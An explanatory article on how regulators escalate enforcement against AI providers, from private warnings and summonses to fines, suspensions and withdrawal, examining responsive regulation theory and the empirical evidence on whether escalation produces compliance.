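# How regulators escalate against AI providers, from informal warnings to suspension

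## What can a regulator do to an AI provider, from a private warning to a shutdown?

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model or offers an AI service under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Public authorities that suspect a provider of breaking the law can call its lawyers, criticise it in public, order changes, impose a fine or have the service switched off. These measures are the steps of an enforcement ladder, ranked from mildest to most severe. Scholars of regulation often draw the ladder as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because, in Braithwaite's account, regulators use the cheaper and less coercive measures first and most often.

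### The laws and the authorities

Most enforcement against AI providers so far rests on laws written for other purposes. In *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, Sun (2026) counted more than 1,825 entries under privacy, data protection and cybersecurity law in a worldwide tracker, spread over 133 jurisdictions. Copyright had roughly 240 and competition law fewer than 180. The tracker includes new rules and guidance as well as enforcement, so these counts measure regulatory activity rather than how often regulators impose penalties. But the best-known interventions fit the same pattern, which Sun attributes to AI companies processing personal data in bulk and to privacy law already having working regulators when chatbots arrived.

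The European Union's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Every member state has an authority that enforces it. When a company operates across borders, one authority takes the lead, usually the one in the country where the company has its European headquarters. For many of the largest technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Content law sets duties for online services about illegal and harmful material. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. The EU has the Digital Services Act, and in August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services with stricter duties (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). Consumer agencies and US state attorneys general can pursue deceptive or unsafe products. Cybersecurity law is important in China,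 where an amendment in force since January 2026 added AI duties to the existing statute.

Statutes about AI itself are arriving later and in pieces. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and most of it was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and fit into many products. Some national authorities are still waiting for their powers. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* that its supervision and enforcement powers under the AI Act depend on forthcoming Irish legislation. American state legislators introduced over 1,200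 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on matters as different as deepfakes and biased hiring software, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

Whichever law applies, the regulator has to act against the right company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one firm trains a model, others adapt it for particular uses, and no single firm fully understands how the whole system works. A regulator can order a company that rents its model from another firm to add a filter, but that company cannot retrain the model.

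### The steps

Regulators can often skip steps. The CNPD's *Powers* lists what the GDPR allows Luxembourg's data protection authority to do. The list includes warnings, orders and bans, and the authority may impose a fine "in addition to, or instead of" the other measures.

The mildest step is private contact, in which officials call or write to a company to ask about a product and raise concerns. They need no legal finding, can act within days and usually don't make the contact public. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary arrangement of this kind, which is separate from formal inquiries and often covers products before they launch in Europe. Such engagements are routine. There were 1,222 in 2025, 498 of them about multinational technology companies, according to *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual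 Report* by the law firm Arthur Cox. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, reports that about 180 AI products and services were discussed between 2021 and 2025. A company can decline to cooperate, but it knows what other powers the regulator has.

A regulatory summons is more formal. The regulator calls a company's managers to a meeting, where they must explain a problem and promise to fix it. The practice is best known from China, where it is called *yuetan*. The regulator can summon a company over a suspected problem and decides whether to tell the public. The closest European counterpart is the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may open with the provider of a general-purpose model before the Commission demands documents or changes. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*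 set out the rules.

The legal force of a request for information depends on its form. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office can ask by "simple request" or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, a false or misleading answer can bring a fine. If the AI Office asks by decision, the company must reply. An incomplete reply can also bring a fine, and daily penalties can accumulate until the company answers in full. The company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the decision. In both cases, the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, but it does not have to show that anyone has broken a rule.

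A public reprimand is a published official finding or warning that names a provider but does not itself impose a fine or restriction. Under the GDPR, an authority can issue a warning when a company's plans are likely to infringe the law, or a reprimand when it finds that the company has already infringed it. Either one counts as a public reprimand only once the authority publishes it. The authority can later retract a reprimand, but customers and investors will already have read it.

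An order to correct specifies what the provider must change and by when. Before adopting such a decision, the AI Office must send the provider its preliminary findings and explain what it is considering. The decision must set a reasonable deadline. Some laws elsewhere instead give the provider a cure period, a set time to fix a violation without penalty. Providers can also avoid an order by offering a commitment, a written promise to make specific changes. Many commitments are not legally binding, but the AI Office can make one binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the provider breaks the promise or supplied incomplete or misleading information.

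Fines require a finding of infringement and take a long time to become final. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes an example from outside AI. The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million for transferring user data to China, and TikTok appealed. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings but left the amount for a later judgment. A fine also leaves the service running as before. Periodic penalty payments are meant to push a company to comply, because they grow each day it disobeys and stop when it complies. The AI Office can set them at up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day.

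The remaining steps take something off the market. A suspension is a temporary official stop to a service, or to one of its functions, in a jurisdiction. It is a partial restriction if it covers only one function, one use of data or one group of users. In July 2024, for instance, Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of personal data for training AI models but left its social networks open. The distinction matters a good deal to the company because stopping the whole service cuts off every user, including those whose use nobody objects to.

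These severe measures can be the fastest a regulator has, apart from a phone call. ISW Legal's *Article 66 Urgency procedure* reproduces the GDPR rule that lets an authority adopt provisional measures at once in exceptional circumstances, without the usual coordination among European regulators. The authority can carry out the full investigation afterwards and then impose a fine.

A regulator can impose a severe measure without making it public or finding wrongdoing. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required a licence before any foreign person could access two of its AI models. Anthropic shut both off for all customers to comply, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's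 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Authorities can stop a service by ordering the provider to act or by ordering other companies to cut it off. Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must ask a court for the second kind of order. A service restriction order binds firms that supply something the service needs, such as payments or advertising. An access restriction order binds the companies that users go through, such as internet carriers and app stores. The court can make an access restriction order when a service restriction order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant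 harm. It can make interim versions of both orders when the provider is only likely to be failing to comply, and these lapse on a set date or when the court rules on the full order. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* notes that Ofcom describes these powers as a response to continuing non-compliance.

An order to the provider can target a single feature, such as image editing, and leave the rest running, but it works only if the provider obeys. A block through carriers works against a foreign company that ignores the regulator's letters, but it is less precise, it doesn't change the product, and users can often get round it with software that disguises their location. Regulators elsewhere also need a court order for some measures. Florida authorities, for example, asked a court in September 2026 to block ChatGPT, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Florida authorities ask court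 to block OpenAI's ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026).

Permanent withdrawal is the last step. The Commission can request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a GDPR authority can make a ban on processing definitive. A court can still annul such a decision, but the provider may have lost its users by then. If the provider had released the model for download, copies stay in circulation even after it is withdrawn. Companies also withdraw products because the law has changed for a whole class of products, rather than because a regulator has acted against their own conduct. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled their AI-companion apps after a new rule in July 2026.

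The speeds in the table are rough and typical; few of them are legal deadlines.

| Step | Who can impose it | Legal finding needed? | Public? | Speed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact | Any regulator | No | Rarely | Days | Nothing to undo |
| Summons | Regulator with power to call in managers | No | Regulator chooses | Days | Publicity cannot |
| Request for information | Regulator | No | Rarely | Days to weeks | Yes; courts can review compulsory ones |
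| Public reprimand | Regulator | For a reprimand, yes; for a warning, no | Yes | Weeks to years | On paper |
| Order to correct | Regulator or court | Usually | Often | Months | Yes |
| Fine | Regulator or court | Yes | Usually | Often years | Yes, on appeal |
| Partial restriction | Regulator or court | Not in urgent cases | Usually | Days if urgent | Yes |
| Suspension | Regulator, ministry or court | Not always | Usually | Hours to weeks | Yes, but lost business stays lost |
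| Permanent withdrawal | Regulator or court | Usually | Usually | Months to years | Hardly |

### Formal and verified compliance

None of these properties reveals whether a measure worked. For that it helps to separate two things that press releases tend to run together.

Suppose a regulator finds that a hypothetical chatbot called Pippin writes crash-diet plans for users who have said they are twelve. The provider signs a letter promising a filter within ten days, files a technical description of it and announces the change on its website. This is formal compliance, which means that the provider has promised, filed or announced what the regulator asked for. A university laboratory then opens accounts in the names of fictional twelve-year-olds and sends Pippin 400 requests for diet plans, some in slang and some in other languages. If none of the requests yields a plan, the provider has reached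 verified compliance, which means that someone other than the provider has tested the service and found that the prohibited conduct has stopped. If 31 of them do, compliance is still only formal, even if the provider made its promise sincerely. A good result applies only to the version the laboratory tested, and the provider may replace the model the following week.

Real cases often end with the letter. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on users' private messages. The Irish regulator had secured "clear commitments" through private engagement and kept the option of further action. The concession is substantial but so far only formal. It is also harder to check than Pippin's diet plans, because training happens inside the company. An outsider's test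 questions would be poor evidence of which messages were used, so somebody would have to inspect the company's records.

A company's own account can be wrong even in a formal investigation. TikTok told the Irish regulator in April 2025 that some European user data had been stored on servers in China, which, as McCann FitzGerald points out, contradicted its evidence to the original inquiry. The AI Office will have better ways to check a provider's account than writing to it. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, it can order access to an AI system and appoint independent experts and auditors, but it does not have to use these powers. After a corrective order, the only report the amendments automatically require is the provider's own description of what it has done.

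## Why would a regulator start softly and escalate only when ignored?

The law often lets a regulator skip steps, so starting with a phone call is a choice. The main argument for it is responsive regulation, the theory that regulators should begin with persuasion, escalate when a firm ignores them and relent when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) developed the theory in *Responsive Regulation* for industries such as nursing homes, coal mining and pharmaceuticals. They wanted to settle a long dispute over whether companies obey only when threatened or can be persuaded. They concluded that each side was right about some companies, and that sometimes both were right about the same company at different times.

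### Mixed motives

Much of the evidence came from fieldwork by one of the two authors, the criminologist John Braithwaite, who interviewed executives, watched companies make decisions and followed inspectors on their rounds. Some managers cared only about profit, but nursing homes in places that never prosecuted anyone still agreed, quite often, to costly changes when an inspector asked. Their managers explained that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. The owners of two depressing homes with low standards kept on residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss.

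Individuals showed different sides too. One administrator cried when inspectors criticised her home, and over three days of observation she was caring, dictatorial and shrewd about money. Inspectors can influence which side they meet. An owner would find it hard to say he cares only about money after an inspector has said that everyone in the room wants the best for the residents.

A regulator that only persuades will therefore fail against firms that comply only when it is in their interest. If it mostly punishes, people who think of themselves as responsible resent being treated as crooks and stop volunteering anything. Punishment also uses up resources. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, a punitive mining inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines, while companies hunt for loopholes and officials write ever narrower rules to close them. The regulator also loses information.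 Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and heads of nursing take a friendly inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. They would have had less reason to help an inspector who treated everyone as a suspect, or one who never punished anybody.

The fieldwork shows that these motives exist but not how common each one is. The book's proportions come from Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls in the Second World War. He thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 percent was convincing. *Building Better Compliance* calls this an "oft-quoted aphorism" and notes that nobody routinely collects comprehensive data on corporate compliance, so the figures are best read as one official's impression.

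### The benign big gun

To deal with all these firms at once, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, punishes a firm that cheats and forgives it once it cooperates again. Their sample pyramid starts with persuasion and escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. They add a second pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed rules that officials have no discretion to waive, so an industry that abuses self-regulation can expect to lose it.

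On this theory, the more severe the sanctions at the top of the pyramid, the more cases end at the bottom, because firms can see what could follow. A regulator that speaks softly while holding severe powers is called a "benign big gun". The term comes from a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found a cluster of agencies with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold. The Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station, and commentators described its method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The study could not measure which agencies got better results, so it shows only that soft talk and severe powers often go together. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it is timid or too close to the industry.

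The reason for keeping the threat in the background is the minimal sufficiency principle, which holds that people are more likely to adopt a rule as their own when the pressure that made them comply was less conspicuous and forceful. The book's example is a taxpayer, Smith, who thinks of a way to cheat, pictures trouble with the tax office, remembers that he is an honest man and never works out the odds of being caught. If an auditor then treats an innocent mistake as fraud, Smith's aim becomes beating the auditor. The psychological support is substantial, with over 50 studies of how outside incentives affect people's later motivation, but the experiments the book describes are mainly on children and college students, so the findings may not apply to the board of an AI company.

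Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, argued that companies currently receive less punishment than prevention requires, so the principle, despite the word "minimal", calls for more convictions of the powerful and far fewer of the poor. He also conceded that there is little evidence that punishing companies deters them. He found much stronger evidence for detecting more offences and responding with a mix of measures that includes punishment.

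Braithwaite explains that he and his colleagues came to think regulators should find strengths and expand them as well as find problems and fix them, so they added a pyramid of supports alongside the pyramid of sanctions. Leading firms raise their own standards above what the law requires, and the regulator then brings lagging firms up to those standards. For example, a regulator could publicise one chatbot provider's working age check and then expect the same from its competitors.

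### Scholz's enforcement game

Starting softly can work even on a firm that cares only about its costs, as Scholz (1984) showed in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

Scholz built his example on two pollution cases in California. In one district, the agency let a manufacturer change its production process instead of installing the required scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The change cut emissions more than a scrubber would have, at considerably lower cost. In another district, a company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law accepted and ran it as inefficiently as it could. Scholz put the annual cost to the firm at about $2 million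 in the cooperative case and $3 million in the fight. He then added two hypothetical outcomes, $1 million for a firm that deceived a trusting agency and $4 million for a firm that cooperated but had to install the scrubber anyway.

If the two sides meet only once, the firm does better by cheating. If they keep meeting and the agency plays tit-for-tat, cheating saves the firm $1 million in this round. But to regain the agency's cooperation, the firm must then comply for a round under full enforcement, which costs $2 million more than cooperation would have. Neither cheating once nor cheating permanently is worthwhile for a firm that values the next round at least half as much as this one. Scholz estimated that an average industrial company valued the next year at 0.8 of the present one, well above the 0.5 threshold.

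The agency can lower the threshold by offering something in return. In another of his examples, the agency lets cooperative firms meet the goal in their own way, which saves them 10 percent and cuts the necessary weight on the future from 0.67 to 0.23. But the more the agency demands in exchange for lenient treatment, the fewer firms will find the bargain worthwhile.

Scholz deliberately left out the delay between catching a violation and punishing it. A variation on his game, with invented numbers, illustrates why that delay matters for AI. Suppose a provider earns 5 a week while it cheats unpunished, 3 a week while it and the regulator cooperate, and 1 a week once they are in conflict. It values each week's earnings at a fraction *d* of the same earnings a week earlier. If it cheats, sanctions start after *k* weeks and never end.

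A provider that always complies gets a total worth 3/(1 − d). One that cheats gets 5 a week for *k* weeks and 1 a week after that, for a total worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when d^k is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With *d* at 0.95, this holds for delays of up to 13 weeks.

| Weeks before sanctions start | Value of cheating | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|
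| 1 | 24 | 60 |
| 4 | 35 | 60 |
| 13 | 59 | 60 |
| 14 | 61 | 60 |
| 26 | 79 | 60 |

A provider with a weight of 0.95 a week is very impatient, since it values a payment due in a year at about 7 percent of the same payment today. At Scholz's 0.8 a year, the regulator could take about three years and still make cheating a mistake. Interest rates alone would not make a provider so impatient, but the weight also includes the chance that there will be no next round. A 5 percent chance each week that the game ends is enough to produce 0.95. A provider may act as if the game were nearly over if it expects to replace its model within months, or believes that winning users this quarter will determine which providers survive.

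Slow escalation works less well when products change quickly. An order that takes six months may arrive after the provider has retired the offending version, and a fine can take years. Ayres and Braithwaite saw rapid technical change as a reason to rely on persuasion, because detailed rules go out of date. With delays this long, persuasion in such an industry also needs a fast sanction behind it.

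Regulators can repair some of the damage by judging the provider on its past conduct even if it now sells a different model, so that the game does not restart with each release. They can also try to take back the profits from cheating, but a late fine has to be large. In the 26-week case, a provider earns 52 more by cheating than by complying. A fine in week 26 would have to be about 72, on top of the lasting sanctions, to make cheating unprofitable.

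The illustration makes the regulator look more effective by assuming that its sanctions never end. Scholz notes that permanent punishment gives a blacklisted firm no reason to reform. But a provider that expects its sanctions to be lifted has less to lose by cheating, so a forgiving regulator needs to respond at least as quickly as the one in the illustration. Its response time is also counted from when the cheating begins, which it may take months to notice.

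Companies have another reason to prolong negotiations, which is that delay postpones the cost of complying and may win them concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite propose raising penalties and inspecting more often while the talks continue. A regulator that stops escalating for as long as a provider is "engaging constructively" gives up this way of discouraging delay.

### What the regulator needs

Tit-for-tat works only if the regulator can tell who is cheating. In Scholz's model, a firm that is never caught has every incentive to evade the rules, and slow detection also weakens the incentive to comply. If the agency takes two years instead of one to find out what a firm did, the weight on the next round drops from 0.8 to 0.64. Scholz contrasted American workplace safety inspectors, who had 1,515 sites each, with California's dairy inspectors, who had 63 each and were known for cooperation.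 The theory is a poor fit for promises that outsiders can hardly check, such as those the Irish regulator obtained over private messages.

The harshest sanction must be one that the regulator could really use. An agency whose only effective power is to put a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the station's owners know this. A regulator would be just as reluctant to suspend a chatbot that a country's schools and offices had come to depend on. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want enough intermediate sanctions that the regulator can answer each refusal with a slightly harsher one. Switching off a single function of an AI service is useful as one of these intermediate sanctions.

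The top step also has to work on firms that do not respond to incentives. Some inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who hated taking government orders so much that they let the state close them down. Fines do not deter such owners, but a suspension at least stops the harm.

A soft start also depends on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again. The book concedes that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that deals with the regulator only once, such as a foreign trader caught at customs. A large AI provider with years of business ahead of it in a country has a reputation with officials to protect, unlike a developer who can relaunch the same app next week under another name. But the conditions that let cooperation grow also favour regulatory capture.

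Firms must be able to count on forgiveness. The cooperative manufacturer in California spent money on its new process without formal approval, because officials would discuss the plan only unofficially, by telephone. Had the agency then insisted on the scrubber, other companies would have been unwise to try the same thing. Scholz also describes a more gradual betrayal, in which an agency uses the resources it saves on cooperative firms to inspect those same firms harder, until they face full enforcement despite having complied. An AI provider that is fined for failures it reported in its own model will likewise learn not to count on forgiveness.

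### Objections

The legal scholars Baldwin and Black broadly admired the theory, but wrote its best-known critique, *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). Drawing on 50 interviews at Britain's environment and food department, they argued that a firm's cooperativeness alone is not enough to guide a regulator. They want regulators to respond also to the firm's attitudes and culture, the institutions around it, how different tools interact, the regulator's own results, and changes in any of these.

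Critics point out that some risks are too grave for a regulator to start softly. A regulator that suspects a model of giving usable help with biological weapons cannot send a letter and wait for the company's response. Defenders of the theory can reply that starting softly is, as Braithwaite puts it, only a presumption, and that a grave enough danger overturns it. The regulator can stop the service first and talk afterwards, as European privacy law already allows in urgent cases. This seems right, but somebody still has to decide which risks are grave, often before the evidence is in.

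Tit-for-tat also assumes that the firm can understand the regulator's moves. Baldwin and Black found that a veterinary service, a payments agency and local councils all enforced British rules on identifying cattle, and they warn that firms in such cases may not know whose demands matter. An AI provider in Europe may hear from a privacy authority, a content regulator and the AI Office about one chatbot, and a promise that satisfies one of them need not satisfy the others. But having more enforcers can also help. Where a state lacks a step in its own escalation process, a trade association or another company may be able to supply the pressure, and Braithwaite recommends building such networks in poor countries that struggle to confront powerful corporations alone. Somebody then has to coordinate the enforcers, which Baldwin and Black note is not always easy.

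The critics' most damaging point for AI may be that competition and industry habits often influence firms more than regulators do. In the game, a provider whose rivals are all cheating earns less than 3 by complying, and an official who is patient with each of them in turn makes matters worse. Baldwin and Black describe an alternative in which the regulator studies its firms first and starts with tougher measures for those unlikely to listen. They report that Braithwaite himself later moved some way towards this. He would still start by negotiating, but then keep talking to virtuous firms, deter calculating ones and incapacitate incompetent or irrational ones. But officials must then sort firms by character, and the 1992 book had warned them against deciding too early that anyone was beyond persuasion. Critics add that regulators who escalate according to a firm's attitude can end up punishing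 a minor offence more heavily than a harmful one.

Another objection is that tit-for-tat depends on moral support for the law. A public penalty shames a company only if its staff, customers and peers think it did something wrong. If they regard the rule as a technicality, they will see escalation as hostility, and Ayres and Braithwaite themselves describe industries in which firms teach one another how to resist. Scholz partly answers this objection, because the firms in his game cooperate out of self-interest and he expected any moral commitment to develop later. But the regulator also needs support, and Baldwin and Black observe that judges, politicians or the public may not back it when it needs to escalate. A company that notices this will take the threat less seriously. Where a government is courting AI investment, the regulator may rarely use its most severe sanctions.

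Braithwaite has himself set limits on the big gun. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) discusses research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. Nonviolent movements with a violent wing did worse than those that stayed disciplined. If a harsher last resort always made persuasion more effective, the violent wing should have helped. Braithwaite accepted that this refutes the benign big gun as a general theory of social action. Suspending a chatbot is very different from armed struggle, so the finding isn't evidence against suspensions, but it does mean regulators can't assume that a harsher top step always helps. The 1992 book had already asked legislatures to cap sanctions, specify which offences could attract them, and allow appeals to independent courts.

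Regulators still adopted the theory widely. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec and Braithwaite, 2015) lists dozens of examples, including the Australian tax office and Ofcom. Ivec and Braithwaite did not evaluate whether any of these had succeeded, and they found it hard to tell which regulators had applied the principles and which had only endorsed them.

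## Does escalation produce compliance in industries where it has been tested?

Researchers have tested parts of responsive regulation theory on taxpayers, builders, paper mills and chemical plants, with mixed results. *Responsive regulation in practice* (van der Heijden, 2020) reviews this research, starting from 1,012 peer-reviewed articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Only 65 assessed how well responsive regulation performed, and only 30 of those used direct observation. Those 30 articles cover 24 separate cases, 19 of them about a form of tit-for-tat.

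Responsive regulation did better than the alternative in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on how individual officials applied it, how firms experienced it and what other reforms were under way. The successes include higher tax revenue in Florida, larger energy savings at Chinese firms and modestly better compliance with human rights standards among garment manufacturers.

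A count like this gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one. Half of the favourable results included no figures, and many researchers had studied a new regime within its first five years. Van der Heijden considers the evidence strong only for taxation, which also supplies most of the figures.

### Do regulators escalate in practice?

An agency can include an enforcement pyramid in its policy documents but rarely use it. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked business firms how they and an agency had reacted to each other during an investigation. They tested two readings of responsive regulation. One was tit-for-tat, and the other was restorative justice, which relies on dialogue about the harm and how to repair it.

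"Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement" found little evidence that regulators used tit-for-tat enforcement. Where they did, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour but not their attitudes. For the restorative approach, there was clearer evidence of better attitudes but no evidence of better behaviour. A regulator that wants a practice to stop quickly will care most about behaviour, while attitudes matter more to one that depends on firms to report their own failures.

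This test is limited because it relies on what firms perceived. Van der Heijden reports that firms tend to think regulators are harsher than they mean to be, so some of the tit-for-tat that the test didn't find may have been leniency that firms didn't notice. That would still be a problem for the theory, since a firm can't respond to a signal it doesn't recognise.

Much of the trouble with escalation starts with the officials who apply it. It gives front-line staff more discretion, and without training or written guidance they may enforce inconsistently or play favourites. One study in the review found that inspectors' reactions depended on the violation, the firm's past record, its apparent willingness to improve, how often they had dealt with it and their general impression of it, so two firms with the same violation could be treated differently. One promising remedy mentioned in the review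 is for inspectors to check one another's decisions. The review also advises regulators to explain at the start how they will escalate, because firms that know little about the rules may experience escalation as bullying.

Regulators can also succeed by starting strictly and relaxing later. In China's Jiangsu province, local officials first enforced a new energy-efficiency rule formally and coercively, then relaxed once they knew the firms and their plans. The early severity showed firms that officials were serious about the rule. The review counts this among its successes for responsive regulation, although the officials began near the top of the pyramid. Its eight favourable cases are therefore stronger evidence for adjusting to a firm's behaviour than for starting softly. The review also reports that where the rule of law is weak, firms may see a friendly regulator as weak.

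### Threats and fines

The cleanest comparison of tough and friendly messages is a randomised experiment on building contractors. *Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run with the US Environmental Protection Agency's regional office for California. Contractors who disturb lead paint in older homes and childcare buildings must hold a certificate, but only about 3 percent of the relevant contractors in California had one. Uncertified contractors could be fined up to $40,576 per violation, but the agency inspected less than 0.5 percent of renovators nationwide each year.

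The researchers randomly divided 25,000 uncertified contractors into five equal groups. One group got no letter. Another got a plain letter that explained the rule, offered help and mentioned possible penalties. The other three groups got the same letter with an added passage. One passage warned that the agency prioritized inspecting uncertified firms and that many of them ended up paying penalties. Another said that the retailer Home Depot hired only certified contractors for such work. The third appealed to the contractor's responsibility for the health of children, customers and employees. The table gives the share of each group that had obtained a certificate four months later.

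| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Inspection warning | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Business opportunity | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |

Sending a letter made far more difference than how it was worded. The inspection warning did better than the plain letter only among contractors who had never held a certificate. Among those whose certificate had lapsed, the difference between the two letters was within the margin of error, which is some evidence against the concern that threats alienate people who are willing to comply. Neither of the friendlier additions, a business pitch and a moral appeal, improved on the plain letter. The business pitch did worse in both groups, and the moral appeal did worse among contractors with lapsed certificates.

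Short and colleagues suggest that contractors had thought they were invisible to regulators and that the warning corrected this. If so, the effect may fade once contractors learn that inspectors rarely follow up. No group received pure persuasion, since even the plain letter mentioned penalties. The largest limitation is that the study measured only formal compliance. Contractors get the certificate by applying online and attesting that their workers have the right training, and nobody checked whether they then sanded old paint more safely.

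Evidence from paper mills is closer to actual conduct and covers real sanctions. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges every month against their permit limits. Between 1988 and 1996, the authorities recorded 423 violations. They imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and took 44 formal non-monetary actions, mostly orders and notices of non-compliance.

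A fine cut the probability of a violation across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the mill that was, so most of the benefit came from the regulator's reputation. The reputation effect fell to about 27 percent in the second year. The orders and notices had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours.

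With only 44 such actions, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. In a cruder check at state level, orders from one to two years earlier were associated with fewer violations, though the result was not statistically significant at conventional levels. The analysis also leaves out telephone calls and informal letters, so it is not evidence against the mildest steps. The estimate for fines rests on only 24 events, and a state that starts imposing fines may be getting tougher in other ways too. The mills reported their own discharges, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that the figures changed when an inspector was present.

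The finding on fines fits responsive regulation quite well, because the theory needs firms to believe that regulators will take the severe steps. The finding on orders is harder to reconcile with the theory. If mills take an order as a sign that a fine comes next, the order should have some effect of its own, but Shimshack and Ward looked for one and did not find it.

### Cooperative relationships

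Evidence from chemical plants seems to point the other way. *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) surveyed American chemical plants that discharge wastewater under federal permits. Of 1,003 plants, 267 completed most of the questionnaire and 215 gave enough information for the full analysis. The study scored each plant's relationship with its regulator from 0 to 7, with one point for each sign of cooperation, such as feeling that officials always treated it fairly, usually dealing with the same official, or never having gone to that official's superiors.

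The outcome measured was how often a plant audited its own compliance with its legal obligations. Each extra point of cooperation was associated with roughly a quarter more audits a year. Plants that had recently had a federal inspection audited themselves less often, which Earnhart and Glicksman tentatively attributed to a more coercive style among federal inspectors.

The range of relationships was narrow, however. About 97 percent of plants called theirs generally cooperative, and only about 2 percent scored on the coercive half of the scale. The study therefore mostly compares friendly relationships with very friendly ones, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a regulator turns punitive. Frequent audits may also be a cause of good relationships rather than a result, since a plant that audits itself every month probably gives officials less to argue about. Earnhart and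 Glicksman ran statistical tests for this and found no sign of it, but such tests depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Audits are also only a means to compliance, although other research they cite found that plants with more audits complied better with their discharge limits.

Earlier comparisons in one literature review mostly favour coercion. Harrison found that Canadian pulp and paper mills, under a mainly cooperative regime, complied significantly less than American ones. Burby concluded that the best state programmes against urban soil erosion tended to be highly coercive. But Burby and Paterson found that cooperation helped much more when a rule set a result to achieve than when it prescribed a particular design.

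### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. A certificate shows that a contractor filed a form, an audit shows that a plant looked for problems, and a discharge report records what a plant released. A friendly regulator could get more audits while a punitive one gets cleaner water, and both sets of findings would be right. Nielsen and Parker's split between attitudes and behaviour fits this explanation.

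The regulators also started with different amounts of credibility. Most contractors had no reason to expect an inspector, so even a single sentence about inspections gave them new information. Paper mills saw an inspector about once a year but seldom saw a fine, so a fine was new information too. The chemical plants dealt with friendly officials who had inspections and sanctions in the background, which the theory calls a benign big gun, so the survey can't show what friendliness would achieve alone. Friendliness may also make sanctions less effective. Short and colleagues cite research on wastewater by Raff and Earnhart, who found that coercive measures lose some of their effect as a regulator's general approach becomes more cooperative.

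Selection is another problem, because regulators tend to be harshest with the worst firms. When Shimshack and Ward allowed for some paper mills being habitually more troublesome, among other corrections, they found that inspections reduced permit violations and that orders had no clear link with them. Without those corrections, mills that had received an order in the past year, or more inspections, appeared more likely to violate their permits. The same bias can make cooperation look more effective than it is, if officials are friendliest to plants that already behave well. Only the lead-paint experiment avoids this bias by design, because it assigned the different letters at random.

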